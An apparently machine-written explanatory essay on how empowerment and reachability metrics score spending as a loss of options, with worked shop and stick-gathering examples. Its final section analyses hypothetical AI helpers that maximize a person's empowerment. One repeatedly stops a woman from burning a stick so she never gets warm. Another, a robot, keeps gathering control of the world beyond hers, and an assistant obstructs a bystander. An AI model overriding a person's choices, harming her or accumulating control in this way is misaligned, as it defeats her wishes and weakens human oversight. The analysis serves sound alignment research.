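# Why empowerment measures count spending and consumption as lost options

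## How empowerment and reachability count a person's options

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much influence an agent (a person, animal or machine) could have over the later state of its surroundings. It is high when the agent could bring about many different futures and zero when its actions make no difference. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for organisms and artificial agents, and others have since proposed it as a goal for AI systems that assist people. Reachability, a related quantity from AI safety research, measures how reliably and quickly an agent can get from one particular state of the world to another.

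Both quantities can fall when people use up what they have, even if they get exactly what they want. Suppose a woman walks into town with thirty dollars and spends it on a dinner she has looked forward to all week. Before she ordered, she could have ended the evening well fed, with a new book, on a train to her sister's, or with the thirty dollars still in her purse. Once she has paid, most of those outcomes are gone, so under many common definitions her empowerment is lower than it was when she reached the restaurant.

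### From actions to bits

In the underlying model, a state is a full description of a situation at one moment, including where the woman is, what she carries, how hungry she is, and how much money she has. At each time step she chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state. This move is called a transition. Where chance plays a part, each possible next state has a probability.

The rest comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy, written H(S), is the uncertainty about a variable S before anyone has seen its value. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a draw from four equally likely outcomes has two. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

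I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Let A be the woman's action and S the state that follows. The mutual information I(A; S) measures how much one can learn about A by observing S. It is large if her actions vary and each leads to a different state. It is zero if her actions have no effect, or if she always does the same thing, since her action is then known in advance. Channel capacity does not depend on how she usually acts, because it is the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions p(a) from which she might draw her actions. It is therefore the most information that her choice of action can carry to the next state.

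In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, took a sequence of n actions as the input and the agent's sensor reading n steps later as the output. Later work often puts the whole state in place of the sensor reading. The n-step empowerment of a state s is then

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S at step n | s)

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) describe the distribution that achieves this maximum as a device for scoring the state. It does not predict anyone's behaviour, and they note that goals do not appear in the definition.

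In a world without chance, calculating empowerment only requires counting the possible outcomes. Each action sequence has one certain result, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information is H(S). Entropy is greatest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can choose its actions to make them so. With N distinct outcomes, the maximum is therefore log₂ N. Salge, Glackin and Polani give this derivation in *Empowerment* (2013), an introductory chapter. The states that a person could bring about from the present one, within the given number of steps or without a time limit, make up her reachable set, and without noise her empowerment is the logarithm of that set's size.

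The standard small example is an agent on an endless square grid. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) let the agent move up, down, left or right. The four moves lead to four different cells, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The earlier *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, also lets the agent stay put, which raises one-step empowerment to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Over two steps, these five actions make 25 sequences, but many end in the same cell. The agent can reach only 13 cells, so two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. In n steps, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells.

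Because the scale is logarithmic, the size of a loss depends on the proportion of options removed. A person who goes from two possible outcomes to one loses a full bit, while a person who goes from 1,000 to 999 loses less than 0.002 bits.

Noise lowers empowerment, sometimes to zero. Suppose a woman must choose between two slot machines that each pay out on half of all pulls. She can win or lose, but her choice of machine doesn't change the odds of either outcome, so her empowerment over the result is zero.

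### Reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of the expected value of γ^N

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor above 0 and no greater than 1. If the best policy is certain to reach y in three steps and γ is 0.9, the reachability is 0.9³, or 0.729. If no policy ever reaches y, the reachability is 0. If γ is 1, speed doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

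Empowerment assigns one number to each state, while reachability assigns one to each pair of states, so fully describing someone's position takes a list with an entry for every destination. If a man swaps his bicycle for a kayak and can reach as many places by water as he once could by road, his empowerment over his location stays the same, but reachability falls for the inland villages and rises for the islands. The two measures also differ on the slot machines, where winning and losing each have an undiscounted reachability of one half on a single pull, although the woman has no control over which she gets.

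Krakovna and colleagues' penalty for side effects, relative reachability, counts only decreases in how reachable each state is. Empowerment and reachability are still similar in simple deterministic worlds, and Klyubin and colleagues described empowerment on the grid as "a simple measure of reachability".

### What the modeller has to choose

Neither the word "empowerment" nor its formula settles how much a dinner costs the diner. That depends on choices which the modeller makes beforehand.

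The window is the number of steps ahead over which options are counted. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a hyperparameter, which the designer sets by hand. In the ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and colleagues used, the highest empowerment of any cell was 2.32 bits with a one-step window and 6.41 bits with a ten-step window. A short window can make money irrelevant. If the nearest shop is ten steps away and the window is five steps, no action sequence within the window includes a purchase, so having money adds no options. Some newer definitions have no sharp cut-off. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses the state at a random stopping time, and the discount factor sets how far ahead that time tends to be.

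Empowerment also depends on whether the window moves. A moving window restarts at every step, so a walker on the open grid with a five-step window can always reach 61 cells. With a fixed deadline, the number of cells she can reach falls from 61 to 41, 25, 13, 5 and then 1 as her five steps run out. Her empowerment drops from 5.93 bits to zero, though she has used up only time.

The output variable is the part of the later state that enters the calculation. Klyubin and colleagues asked whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if the output is only the page that lies open, but different results if it includes the feeling in the hands. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) formally defines an output variable as a projection from full states onto a smaller set of outcomes. When Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable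 box on their grid, a walker with a five-step window had an empowerment of 5.93 bits everywhere if the output was only the walker's position. Including the box's position raised this to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, which corresponds to about 221 combinations of final positions for the walker and the box. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole route as the output, which gives 25 two-step routes on the open grid instead of 13 destinations.

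If the output is limited to the diner's location, her thirty dollars matter only as train fare, but if it includes the contents of her purse, each amount she might have left is a separate outcome. Some designers restrict the output on purpose. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) defined empowerment over an agent's inventory in a survival game. They left out health, hunger and thirst because precise control over health would include the ability to lower it.

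Money can also limit which action sequences count as inputs. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* includes a variant called feasible empowerment, which counts an action sequence only if its total cost fits the agent's starting budget. With everything else fixed, a smaller budget can remove sequences but never add any.

Finally, the modeller must choose whether to measure what a person could do or what she does. Potential empowerment is the channel capacity described above, the influence a person could have from a state. Effective empowerment is the mutual information given how she actually acts. The distinction goes back to Capdepuy, and Ji and colleagues illustrate it with a hiker. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak, from which many trails lead down, and stays there. A hiker who maximizes effective empowerment walks down the trails, taking a different one for each choice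 she makes.

A restaurant with four dishes offers 2 bits of potential empowerment to anyone who can afford them all. A customer who orders each dish equally often also has 2 bits of effective empowerment over the meal, while one who always orders the soup has none. The choice of measure therefore changes what counts as a loss. If the woman would never have taken the train, spending the fare on dinner lowers her potential empowerment but need not lower her effective empowerment.

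### Spending, and the place of money in the original argument

Spending means any act that uses up money, time or materials. It is consumption when the person enjoys the benefit at once and it opens no later options, as with a film or a hot bath. It is investment when it opens later options. Salge and colleagues begin their 2013 chapter by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and they expect most people to say yes even with no bottle nearby. Buying the corkscrew is investment, while drinking the wine is consumption. Many purchases are both. A dinner also keeps the diner alive, so in a model where a starved agent can do nothing, part of its price buys future options.

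Money was part of the case for empowerment from the beginning. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted one utility function, a rule for scoring situations, that could serve any organism without a designer adjusting it to each task, and they proposed channel capacity. They started from things that different creatures seem to pursue. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and move to more places, high status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and, they wrote, "to a person more money means more opportunities and more options". They also cited the board game Othello, whose players had improved their strategy by attending to mobility, the number of moves open to them.

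In the companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues suggest that someone who doesn't know what to do would do well to choose actions that lead to more status, power, money and control. They summarize the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". This is sensible, but it compares a richer person with a poorer one when neither has anything particular to buy. The diner does know what to do, and everything else is not equal, because she now has the dinner. Salge and colleagues warned more generally that an algorithm that maximizes empowerment will not seek out a state someone wants if that state is not highly empowered.

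### Why empowerment became a goal for helpers

A helper here is an AI system whose objective is another person's empowerment, such as the diner's. This objective is attractive because the system does not have to find out what the person wants. The usual alternative is to infer her goal from her behaviour and then work towards it, which can fail when she acts erratically or when her real goal is not among those the system considers.

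Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that door. A robot that raises her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not raise it further, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C. In a simulated test, they trapped a person behind four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that chose between two candidate goals succeeded in all 100 trials when the true goal was one of them, and in 55% when it was not. The empowerment-maximizing assistant always succeeded without knowing the goal, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the other assistant had the true goal among its candidates. Walking around the grid did not use up anything the person might have wanted to keep.

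Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) follow the same reasoning in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a language model to help programmers without telling it what the programmers were trying to build or having it infer this. Heitzig and Potham (2026) also follow this reasoning in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, citing arguments that human goals change and that observers cannot reliably identify them. But they object that channel capacity cannot be clearly interpreted as an ability to attain goals, and they replace it with a measure built on many possible goals.

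*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) supports the approach with a proof that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of a person's average reward. The proof assumes that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, and that she and the helper could reach any state from where they start, given unlimited time. The second assumption holds for a walker on an open grid, but not for someone who has eaten her dinner and has no way to earn back the thirty dollars.

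## A shopper with a purse: why spending lowers the count

The diner in town had too many possible evenings to list, but a small shop can have few enough outcomes to list them all and see the count fall as the shopper spends. The shoppers and prices below are imaginary, and their scores come from simple counting. Each action takes one time step, nothing is random unless stated, and the output variable is everything the shopper owns, including her coins.

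A woman enters a shop with one coin. The shop sells four different keepsakes at one coin each and never buys anything back. She can leave with the coin or with any one of the keepsakes, so she has five possible outcomes and her empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. She buys a glass fish. Her only possible outcome now is to keep the fish, so her empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero.

The fish may have been exactly what she came for, but that doesn't affect the calculation. If a thief had taken her coin at the door, she would also have had only one possible outcome, so her empowerment would have been zero bits, the same as after the purchase.

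How much the lost 2.32 bits matter to her depends on whether she already knew what she wanted. Ji and colleagues proved that in worlds with a finite number of states, high potential empowerment guarantees an agent some ability to adapt to a reward it has not yet learned. The guarantee requires that the possible rewards be spread evenly in all directions. The team also found that a highly empowered state may give no such ability when some rewards are more likely than others. A woman who wants only the fish gains nothing by keeping her coin, but one buying a present for a stranger is close to the even case and has good reason to keep it until she learns more.

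### More coins never mean fewer outcomes

Klyubin and colleagues wrote that more money means more options. A slightly weaker statement has a short proof in worlds without chance, as long as the price and effect of each action don't depend on wealth.

A shopper with c + k coins can afford every sequence of actions that a shopper with c coins can. Each of these sequences brings both shoppers the same goods and leaves the richer one with k more coins. If two sequences lead the poorer shopper to different final states, they also lead the richer one to different final states, because adding k coins to both states cannot make them the same. The richer shopper can therefore reach at least as many final states as the poorer one.

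If a purchase's only lasting effect is that the buyer has less money, it therefore cannot raise her score, provided the windows before and after the purchase are equally long. After a concert or a haircut that has no later effects, she has the same goods as before and less money.

The condition about prices and effects is necessary. Suppose a man's purse holds at most two coins, and at each step he can either earn a coin or rest. If he starts with one coin, he can have one or two at the next step. If he starts with two, he will still have two whatever he does, so the extra coin leaves him with one fewer option. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, likewise gave a simulated forager an energy store with a maximum level, beyond which food adds nothing. A state benefit that stops above a certain income also breaks the condition.

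### Why a person's own act cannot add to what she can reach

Without a time limit, a stronger result holds, which is that nothing a person does can add to the states she can reach. Let R(s) be the set of states she can reach from state s, including s itself. If an act takes her from s to a new state s′, then she could already have reached anything in R(s′) from s, by doing that act first and then carrying on. So R(s′) lies inside R(s).

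If she can get back from s′ to s, the same argument works in reverse, so R(s) and R(s′) are identical. If she cannot, s belongs to R(s) but not to R(s′), so an act she cannot undo always removes at least one state, the one she just left.

The proof applies equally to a dinner and a university degree. Anything a degree allows a graduate to do was already open to the applicant, who could enrol, graduate and then do it. By this count, a person can at best preserve her options, by avoiding every step she cannot reverse.

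The proof covers only her own acts in a world without chance. A helper can enlarge the set by bringing about something she could never have managed alone. Luck can also raise empowerment. A woman who spends her only coin on a lottery ticket and wins a thousand has far more control over what happens next than she had before. This is possible because she could not have chosen to win.

### What a short window hides

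The size of the loss depends heavily on the window. Suppose a man buys one-coin meals whose only lasting effect is to leave fewer coins in his purse. At each step he either eats or waits. With seven coins and a seven-step window, he can end with anywhere from zero to seven coins, which is eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits. After four meals he has three coins left, which give him four possible outcomes, or 2 bits.

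In general, with c coins and n steps he has min(c, n) + 1 outcomes. Over seven steps, his first meal lowers his empowerment by 0.19 bits, and the meal he buys with his last coin lowers it by a full bit.

With a three-step window, the same four meals don't lower the score. When he has seven coins, he can eat at most three meals in that window, so he has four possible outcomes, or 2 bits. After four meals he has three coins, and still has four possible outcomes. The fifth meal leaves him with two coins and is the first to lower the score, to 1.58 bits. A designer who tested such a measure only on well-off people could easily conclude that it doesn't penalize spending.

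Spending lowers the count even if the man remembers his meals. Klyubin and colleagues allowed the output to include an agent's memory. If the man remembers what he did at each step, every different sequence of eating and waiting is a separate outcome. With seven coins and seven steps, there are 128 sequences, or 7 bits. After four meals he can afford at most three more, which leaves 64 sequences over the next seven steps, or 6 bits, so he has again lost one bit. His memories of the four meals don't add to the count because he will have them in every possible future.

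Designers can limit computation by keeping windows short. With five actions, a ten-step window contains nearly ten million action sequences. Long windows also work poorly in the mazes and grids where researchers usually test empowerment. In the gridworld that Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) used in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, an agent with a 32-step window could reach most cells from anywhere, so almost every cell had the same score. Salge and colleagues call the general problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do anything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

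As the window grows, a person's location matters less and less to how she scores, because she can always walk back. Spent coins, and anything else she can't get back, still count in full against her score.

Schneider and colleagues addressed flat scores with discounted empowerment, which adds up the scores for many windows and gives longer windows less weight. If the one-step window has a weight of 1 and each longer window, up to seven steps, has half the weight of the one before, the man with seven coins scores 2.88 at first and 2.76 after four meals. The discounted sum therefore falls slightly, although his score for the three-step window did not fall.

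Ji and colleagues' definition, which uses the state at a random stopping time, also reduces the loss without removing it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the woman with one coin has 1.92 bits of potential empowerment instead of 2.32. With a factor of 0.5, she has exactly 1 bit. The score is lower because the process sometimes stops while she still has her coin, and that state doesn't show what she was about to buy. Once she owns the fish, she has zero bits at any discount factor.

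*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) objects that the choice of window is arbitrary, and gives an example in which a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles as the window grows. This cannot happen in the shops described here, because the shopper can always wait one step and then do what she would have done anyway. A longer window therefore never gives her fewer outcomes. If her purse is finite and she has no income, the count stops rising once she has time to spend everything, which takes seven steps for the man with seven coins. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) describes the time horizon as the essential free parameter of empowerment, but similarly finds that, for a class of physical control problems, the dynamics alone may produce a characteristic horizon.

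### Waiting under a deadline and under a moving window

Time is also a resource, and under a fixed deadline, using it reduces the options that remain. Suppose a shopper has three coins, three steps before the shop closes, and a choice of two kinds of keepsake at one coin each. She can buy any combination of up to three items, which gives ten outcomes, or 3.32 bits.

If she waits for one step, she still has three coins but only two steps left, so she can buy at most two items and has six possible outcomes. If she buys a keepsake instead, she has two coins and two steps left, and again six possible outcomes. Either choice reduces her empowerment by 0.74 bits, so by this count she has no reason to prefer saving or spending.

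With a moving window, the shopper always has three steps ahead of her, so waiting doesn't use up any of her time. If she waits, she still has three coins and her count stays at ten, but if she buys something, she has two coins left and her count falls to six. An agent that always chose the action with the higher count would wait, face the same choice at the next step, and never buy anything. The formula has no term for saving, so this hoarding comes entirely from restarting the window at each step.

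*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a closely related failure in agents that pursue rewards. The agent in its example cares only about the next two steps. At each step it can collect a reward or move on to a place where the reward is slightly larger. At first it moves on, planning to collect a reward of two thirds at the next step. When that step comes, a larger reward lies one step further on, so it changes its plan and moves on again. It does this forever and never collects a reward. An agent with a fixed lifetime keeps to its plans, but its designer has to know that lifetime in advance.

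Among rules that move forward with the agent, only geometric discounting, which shrinks the weight of each later step by the same factor, avoids such changes of plan. A geometric discounter can still be short-sighted, though. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that it has an effective horizon, and that for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Consistency would not help in the keepsake shop anyway, because the agent that maximizes its count over a moving window never plans to buy.

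### When spending scores as a gain

Some purchases can still raise the count if the time window is too short for a person to both buy something and use it. Without a time limit, her own acts never add to what she can reach.

Suppose a shop displays one kind of keepsake at one coin. For another coin it sells a catalogue, and anyone who owns the catalogue can order two further kinds at the same price. A shopper arrives with three coins. If she buys the catalogue, she has two coins left and a choice of three kinds. Her number of possible outcomes before and after the purchase depends on the window:

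| Moving window | Before buying the catalogue | After buying it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 outcomes (1.58 bits) | 4 outcomes (2.00 bits) |
| 2 steps | 7 outcomes (2.81 bits) | 10 outcomes (3.32 bits) |
| 3 steps | 14 outcomes (3.81 bits) | 10 outcomes (3.32 bits) |

With a one-step window, she starts with three outcomes: keep her coins, buy the keepsake or buy the catalogue. Buying the catalogue leaves no time to order from it, so it counts as one outcome. Once she has it, she can keep her two coins or buy any of the three kinds, which makes four outcomes.

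With three steps, she has time to buy the catalogue and then spend both of her remaining coins. She owns the catalogue in ten of her fourteen possible outcomes. In the other four, she owns zero to three of the displayed keepsakes without it. Buying the catalogue rules out those four, leaving ten. The purchase was a gain over the shorter window, but it is now a loss because the three-step count already included the option to buy the catalogue.

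The choice between a deadline and a moving window also affects whether she should buy the catalogue at once. These are the numbers of outcomes left after her first action, if she starts with three coins and three steps:

| First action | Fixed deadline | Moving window |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 7 | 14 |
| Buy the displayed keepsake | 7 | 7 |
| Buy the catalogue | 10 | 10 |

Under a fixed deadline, the catalogue is the best first purchase, because any delay leaves less time to use it. Under a moving window, waiting is better, and by the same margin at every later step, so the agent never buys the catalogue. Its score still always includes the outcomes that the catalogue would open. That makes this example closer to Lattimore and Hutter's procrastinator than the keepsake shop was.

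*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a key, comparing an agent's empowerment with and without it at each cell of a gridworld that has a locked door. When the agent looks ahead a few single moves, the key raises its empowerment only near the door. When each step of the calculation is a whole plan for reaching a goal, the gain extends across the entire grid. The comparison leaves out what the agent gave up to get the key, and if the agent could have fetched the key within the window, its count would already have included the rooms behind the door.

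A purchase can also make existing actions more reliable. Suppose a woman's wheelchair control has two settings, left and right, and turns her the wrong way 11% of the time. If the output is only the direction of the turn, the control's capacity is 1 − H(0.11) = 0.5 bits, where H(0.11) is the entropy of an event with a probability of 11%. A repair that removes the errors raises the capacity to 1 bit, although she still has just two settings and two directions. This gain also depends on a short window. If she could make the repair herself and then turn, a two-step window would give her 1 bit both before and after the repair.

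Practice can raise empowerment, as a repair can. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), by Ioannis Tsiokos, gave an agent on a ring of positions three levels of skill, with fewer slips at each higher level. The agent's median two-step empowerment rose from 0.73 bits to 1.00 and then 1.34. Tsiokos set the cost of every action to zero, so the figures measure what skill adds for an agent that already has it and leave out what the agent would have to spend to acquire it.

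Food is the most familiar case. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's model, a forager lives on a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. It uses one unit of energy per time step and can never move again if its energy reaches zero. It gains energy by landing on a source that contains food, and in one version, its visits can also deplete the source. Eating uses up food but preserves the forager's ability to act. Agents that maximized empowerment tended to stay around a single food source, while agents that maximized the variety of their future paths travelled between the two.

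A hungry shopper shows why such a meal can count as both a gain and a loss. She has three coins, two kinds of keepsake to choose from, and a three-step window. Unless she spends her next step eating a one-coin loaf, she will collapse and be unable to do anything more. Before she acts, she has nine possible outcomes. In three of them, she waits or buys one of the two keepsakes, then collapses. In the other six, she eats the loaf, then buys up to two keepsakes. Eating leaves her with six possible outcomes over the following three steps, which is fewer than the nine she started with but more than the one she would have after waiting.

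Her score is 0.58 bits lower than it was just before she ate the loaf, because she has lost the three outcomes in which she collapsed. It is still 2.58 bits higher than it would have been if she had waited. Which comparison matters depends on how someone uses the score. An agent choosing its next action compares the results of its possible actions with each other, so it would buy the loaf. But a rule that penalized every drop from the previous state would count the loaf as harm.

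Buying removes no options if the shopper can resell at full price. If the first shop bought its keepsakes back for one coin each, the woman with the glass fish could return it and have her coin again, or exchange it for any of the other three keepsakes. She could reach all five states from any of them, so her empowerment would be 2.32 bits before and after the purchase, as long as it was measured over at least two steps. In one step she could only keep the fish or sell it, which gives 1 bit. If the shop kept part of the price, she could not return to her starting state without other income, so buying would again remove at least that state.

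### Counting only what the budget allows

So far the shopper's coins have entered the calculation twice. They determine what she can buy, and any coins left over are part of the outcome. Tsiokos's feasible empowerment uses the budget only to limit the actions. With a starting budget r(s₀) and a cost c(aₜ) for the action at step t, it admits a sequence of H actions only if

c(a₀) + c(a₁) + … + c(a_{H−1}) ≤ r(s₀)

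In Tsiokos's experiments, the output was the agent's position on the ring, so leftover budget was not an outcome in itself.

If the output is only the man's location, a purchase lowers his score only when it puts a destination out of reach. Suppose he has seven coins and lives in a village where a three-coin train ticket takes him to any of four towns. He can stay or go to one of the towns, which gives him five outcomes, or 2.32 bits. After four meals he has three coins and can still afford a ticket, so his score has not changed. The fifth meal leaves him with two coins, too few for a ticket, and his score drops to zero. When the output included his purse, every meal lowered his score over a seven-step window.

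Checking only the starting budget is simple, but it can give wrong answers, as Tsiokos notes. A woman with one coin may be able to earn another this morning and buy a two-coin ticket this afternoon. The rule excludes this plan because it costs more than her starting budget. The rule can also admit plans that would fail partway, for instance if a thief empties her purse before she gets to the station.

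Models with continuous actions need some such limit. Salge and colleagues explain that if an agent could make its actions as large as it liked, it could make every outcome distinguishable despite the noise, and its empowerment would be infinite. They therefore cap the average power of the actions. For a single channel with one unit of noise and no amplification, the capacity with P units of power is ½ log₂(1 + P). Fifteen units give 2 bits and three units give 1 bit, so cutting the power by four fifths halves the score. This cap limits how strongly the agent can act, but it isn't a store the agent can run down. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise includes energy use in the definition, along with the time horizon and the resolution at which outcomes count as different.

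Tsiokos also tested what happens when an agent has to pay for its own upkeep. Noise can damage a part of the agent, and a repair always works if the agent can afford it. Tsiokos varied the probability of damage from 0 to 0.7 and the cost of a repair from 0 to 7, using an eight-by-eight grid of settings. For each setting, he found the viable states, from which the agent could be certain of staying solvent and undamaged indefinitely, and took the median two-step empowerment over them.

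This median ranged from zero to 2.32 bits, which is log₂ 5. As damage became more likely and repairs more expensive, the number of viable states fell from as many as 56 to none, and empowerment collapsed along the same boundary. This suggests that spending preserves options, since an agent that cannot pay for repairs ends up with none. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because part of the collapse follows from the definitions. Tsiokos sets empowerment to zero by convention when a setting has no viable states. The viability test is also severe, because it disqualifies a state if the agent cannot rule out damage, however unlikely. An agent that failed this test might still have had considerable influence over its position for many steps.

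A separate comparison switched off parts of the model one at a time. The full model had a median of 1.66 bits. With repair switched off, no viable states remained and the score was zero. With costs switched off, the median fell to 0.79 bits. Removing costs can only add action sequences, which never lowers channel capacity, so the switch must have changed something else, either how the agent moved or which states went into the median. The difference between the two medians therefore does not measure the effect of money alone.

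## A helper in a stick-gathering world

The shopper with her coins was alone, so nobody could give her more coins or stop her from spending them. A helper whose objective is her empowerment might do either. We can use a small invented world to work out which it would choose. Nobody has run this world as an experiment, and its scores come from counting.

A woman lives in a hut with b sticks. At each step she can wait, burn a stick for warmth, or turn one into a basket or a rake. The warmth is gone by the next step, and the baskets and rakes have no further use. A helper can bring her more sticks. The output variable is how many sticks, baskets and rakes are in the hut. The window moves forward with each step, and nothing is random. Unless stated otherwise, the count is made as if the helper stays idle during the window.

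### Twenty outcomes from three sticks

In a window of n steps, the woman can use at most m sticks, where m is the smaller of n and b. Each outcome divides these m sticks into four groups: burnt, made into baskets, made into rakes, and left alone. The order in which she does things makes no difference to what is in the hut at the end. The number of outcomes is therefore the number of ways to divide m identical things among four groups:

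C(m + 3, 3) = (m + 3)(m + 2)(m + 1) / 6

With three sticks and three steps, she has 64 possible action sequences but only 20 possible outcomes, so her empowerment is 4.32 bits. If she burns a stick, she has two left but still three steps, because empowerment is always measured over the next three steps. She can then reach 10 outcomes, which gives 3.32 bits, exactly 1 bit less than before. Making a basket instead also leaves her with two sticks and 10 outcomes, so it gets the same score as the fire, even though the fire keeps her warm for the evening and the basket is useless.

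Burning a stick reduces her options even when the output doesn't count the leftover sticks. If the output records only the baskets and rakes, she goes from 10 outcomes to 6, a loss of 0.74 bits. If the output is her whole route through the window, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define it, she goes from 64 routes to 37, a loss of 0.79 bits. Du and colleagues scored their gridworld in much the same way, by taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states for the person and the blocks, but they sampled 1,000 trajectories instead of listing every one.

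### When gathering pays

Each extra stick adds less than the one before. The b-th stick adds log₂(1 + 3/b) bits, as long as the window is at least b steps long:

| Sticks in the store | Outcomes | Empowerment | Gain from the last stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 2 | 10 | 3.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 3 | 20 | 4.32 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 4 | 35 | 5.13 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 10 | 286 | 8.16 bits | 0.38 bits |
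| 100 | 176,851 | 17.43 bits | 0.04 bits |

The last column, read from the bottom up, also shows how much empowerment she loses by burning a stick for a fire. She loses 0.04 bits if she burns one of a hundred sticks and 2 bits if she burns her only stick.

The gain never reaches zero in the table because the window grows with the store. With a fixed window, the gain drops to zero once the store equals the window. If the window is three steps, a fourth stick adds nothing, because the woman could not use it in time, and her count stays at 20. If the window is four steps, the same stick raises the count from 20 to 35. When she has more sticks than the window has steps, burning one doesn't lower her count, just as the first four meals didn't lower the count of the man with seven coins and a three-step window. A helper that plans several steps ahead could still have a reason to gather a surplus,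 so that later fires don't lower her count.

Once a helper has stocked her store with as many sticks as the window has steps, it can still raise her score by giving her new things to do with them. If it teaches her to carve spoons, three sticks and three steps give her 35 outcomes instead of 20, the same gain a fourth stick would bring with a longer window.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a case in which gathering has no such stopping point. A robot can open a series of boxes, each holding switches that control separate aspects of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels that a human can read. The robot hands the person the readable switches and moves on to the next box. It keeps the others, because handing over switches she can't use would only delay the next useful ones. It ends up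 controlling more of the world than she does, although it gathers only for her sake. The paper's score counts attainable goals instead of using channel capacity, but the incentive to keep gathering is the same, because every box adds something new.

### Why her own fires can only cost her

The helper's gift raises the woman's score because she could not have produced it herself. While the helper is idle, a woman with three sticks cannot end up with four, so the gift of a fourth stick adds every outcome that requires it. Lighting a fire, however, is her own act, and her count already included everything she could do afterward. Using her sticks can therefore only remove outcomes, as proved earlier for any act of her own.

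The same is true of sticks she could fetch from the wood herself. Once the window is long enough, a stick on the pile raises her score if the helper carried it in, but not if she did.

This asymmetry depends on leaving the helper's future actions out of the count. Suppose instead that the count includes a helper who reliably adds one stick at every step. Whether she starts with one stick or fifty, she can use a stick at each of the three steps, so she has 20 outcomes. Making a fire then doesn't reduce her outcomes, provided it doesn't empty the store before the next stick arrives. In general, spending doesn't lower her empowerment if supplies are certain to arrive as fast as she uses them.

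The helper may also take sticks from a wood that a neighbour uses, leaving the neighbour with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, looked for losses to third parties in small gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They trained the assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The bystander was worse off in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities. In some layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal square. The boxes and floor space were never used up, so these losses came from obstruction alone.

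### Locking the store or delaying the fire

The helper scores the same for saving a stick as for gathering one. If the woman burns a stick and the helper brings another, she still has three at the next step. If the helper stops her from burning one, she also has three. The helper would choose whichever is easier, which may be stopping her if the wood is a long walk away.

A helper that maximizes the woman's empowerment would not lock the store for good, though that is the crudest way to save sticks. With the store locked she could only wait, which leaves her one outcome and 0 bits of empowerment. Letting her burn a stick leaves her with 3.32 bits.

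The helper might, however, hold the door shut for a single step. If we count outcomes as though the helper will be idle from then on, the woman still has three sticks and 20 outcomes after the delay. If she had burnt a stick, she would have had 10 outcomes, so the delay scores 1 bit higher. The helper faces the same comparison at each later step and delays her again, so she never lights her fire. The procrastinating agent also kept postponing, but here the helper postpones the fire and the woman goes cold.

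Heitzig and Potham found a milder version of this incentive in a robot that takes orders. Their robot commits in advance to asking for confirmation a certain number of times before it acts. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, the best number is two. In a 2026 version, they also discount the time that the confirmations take, and the best number falls to one. Both calculations assume that the robot values only the person's present power. A robot that also valued her later power would ask more times, because each delay extends her chance to choose, which an irreversible act would end.

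Their robot eventually obeys, because otherwise the person could not attain her goal. They add that a robot maximizing channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation, and that with a discounted version of channel capacity it would obey at once. Their robot differs from the helper in the hut because they include its commitment in what they score, while the helper starts afresh at each step and assumes that it is about to step aside.

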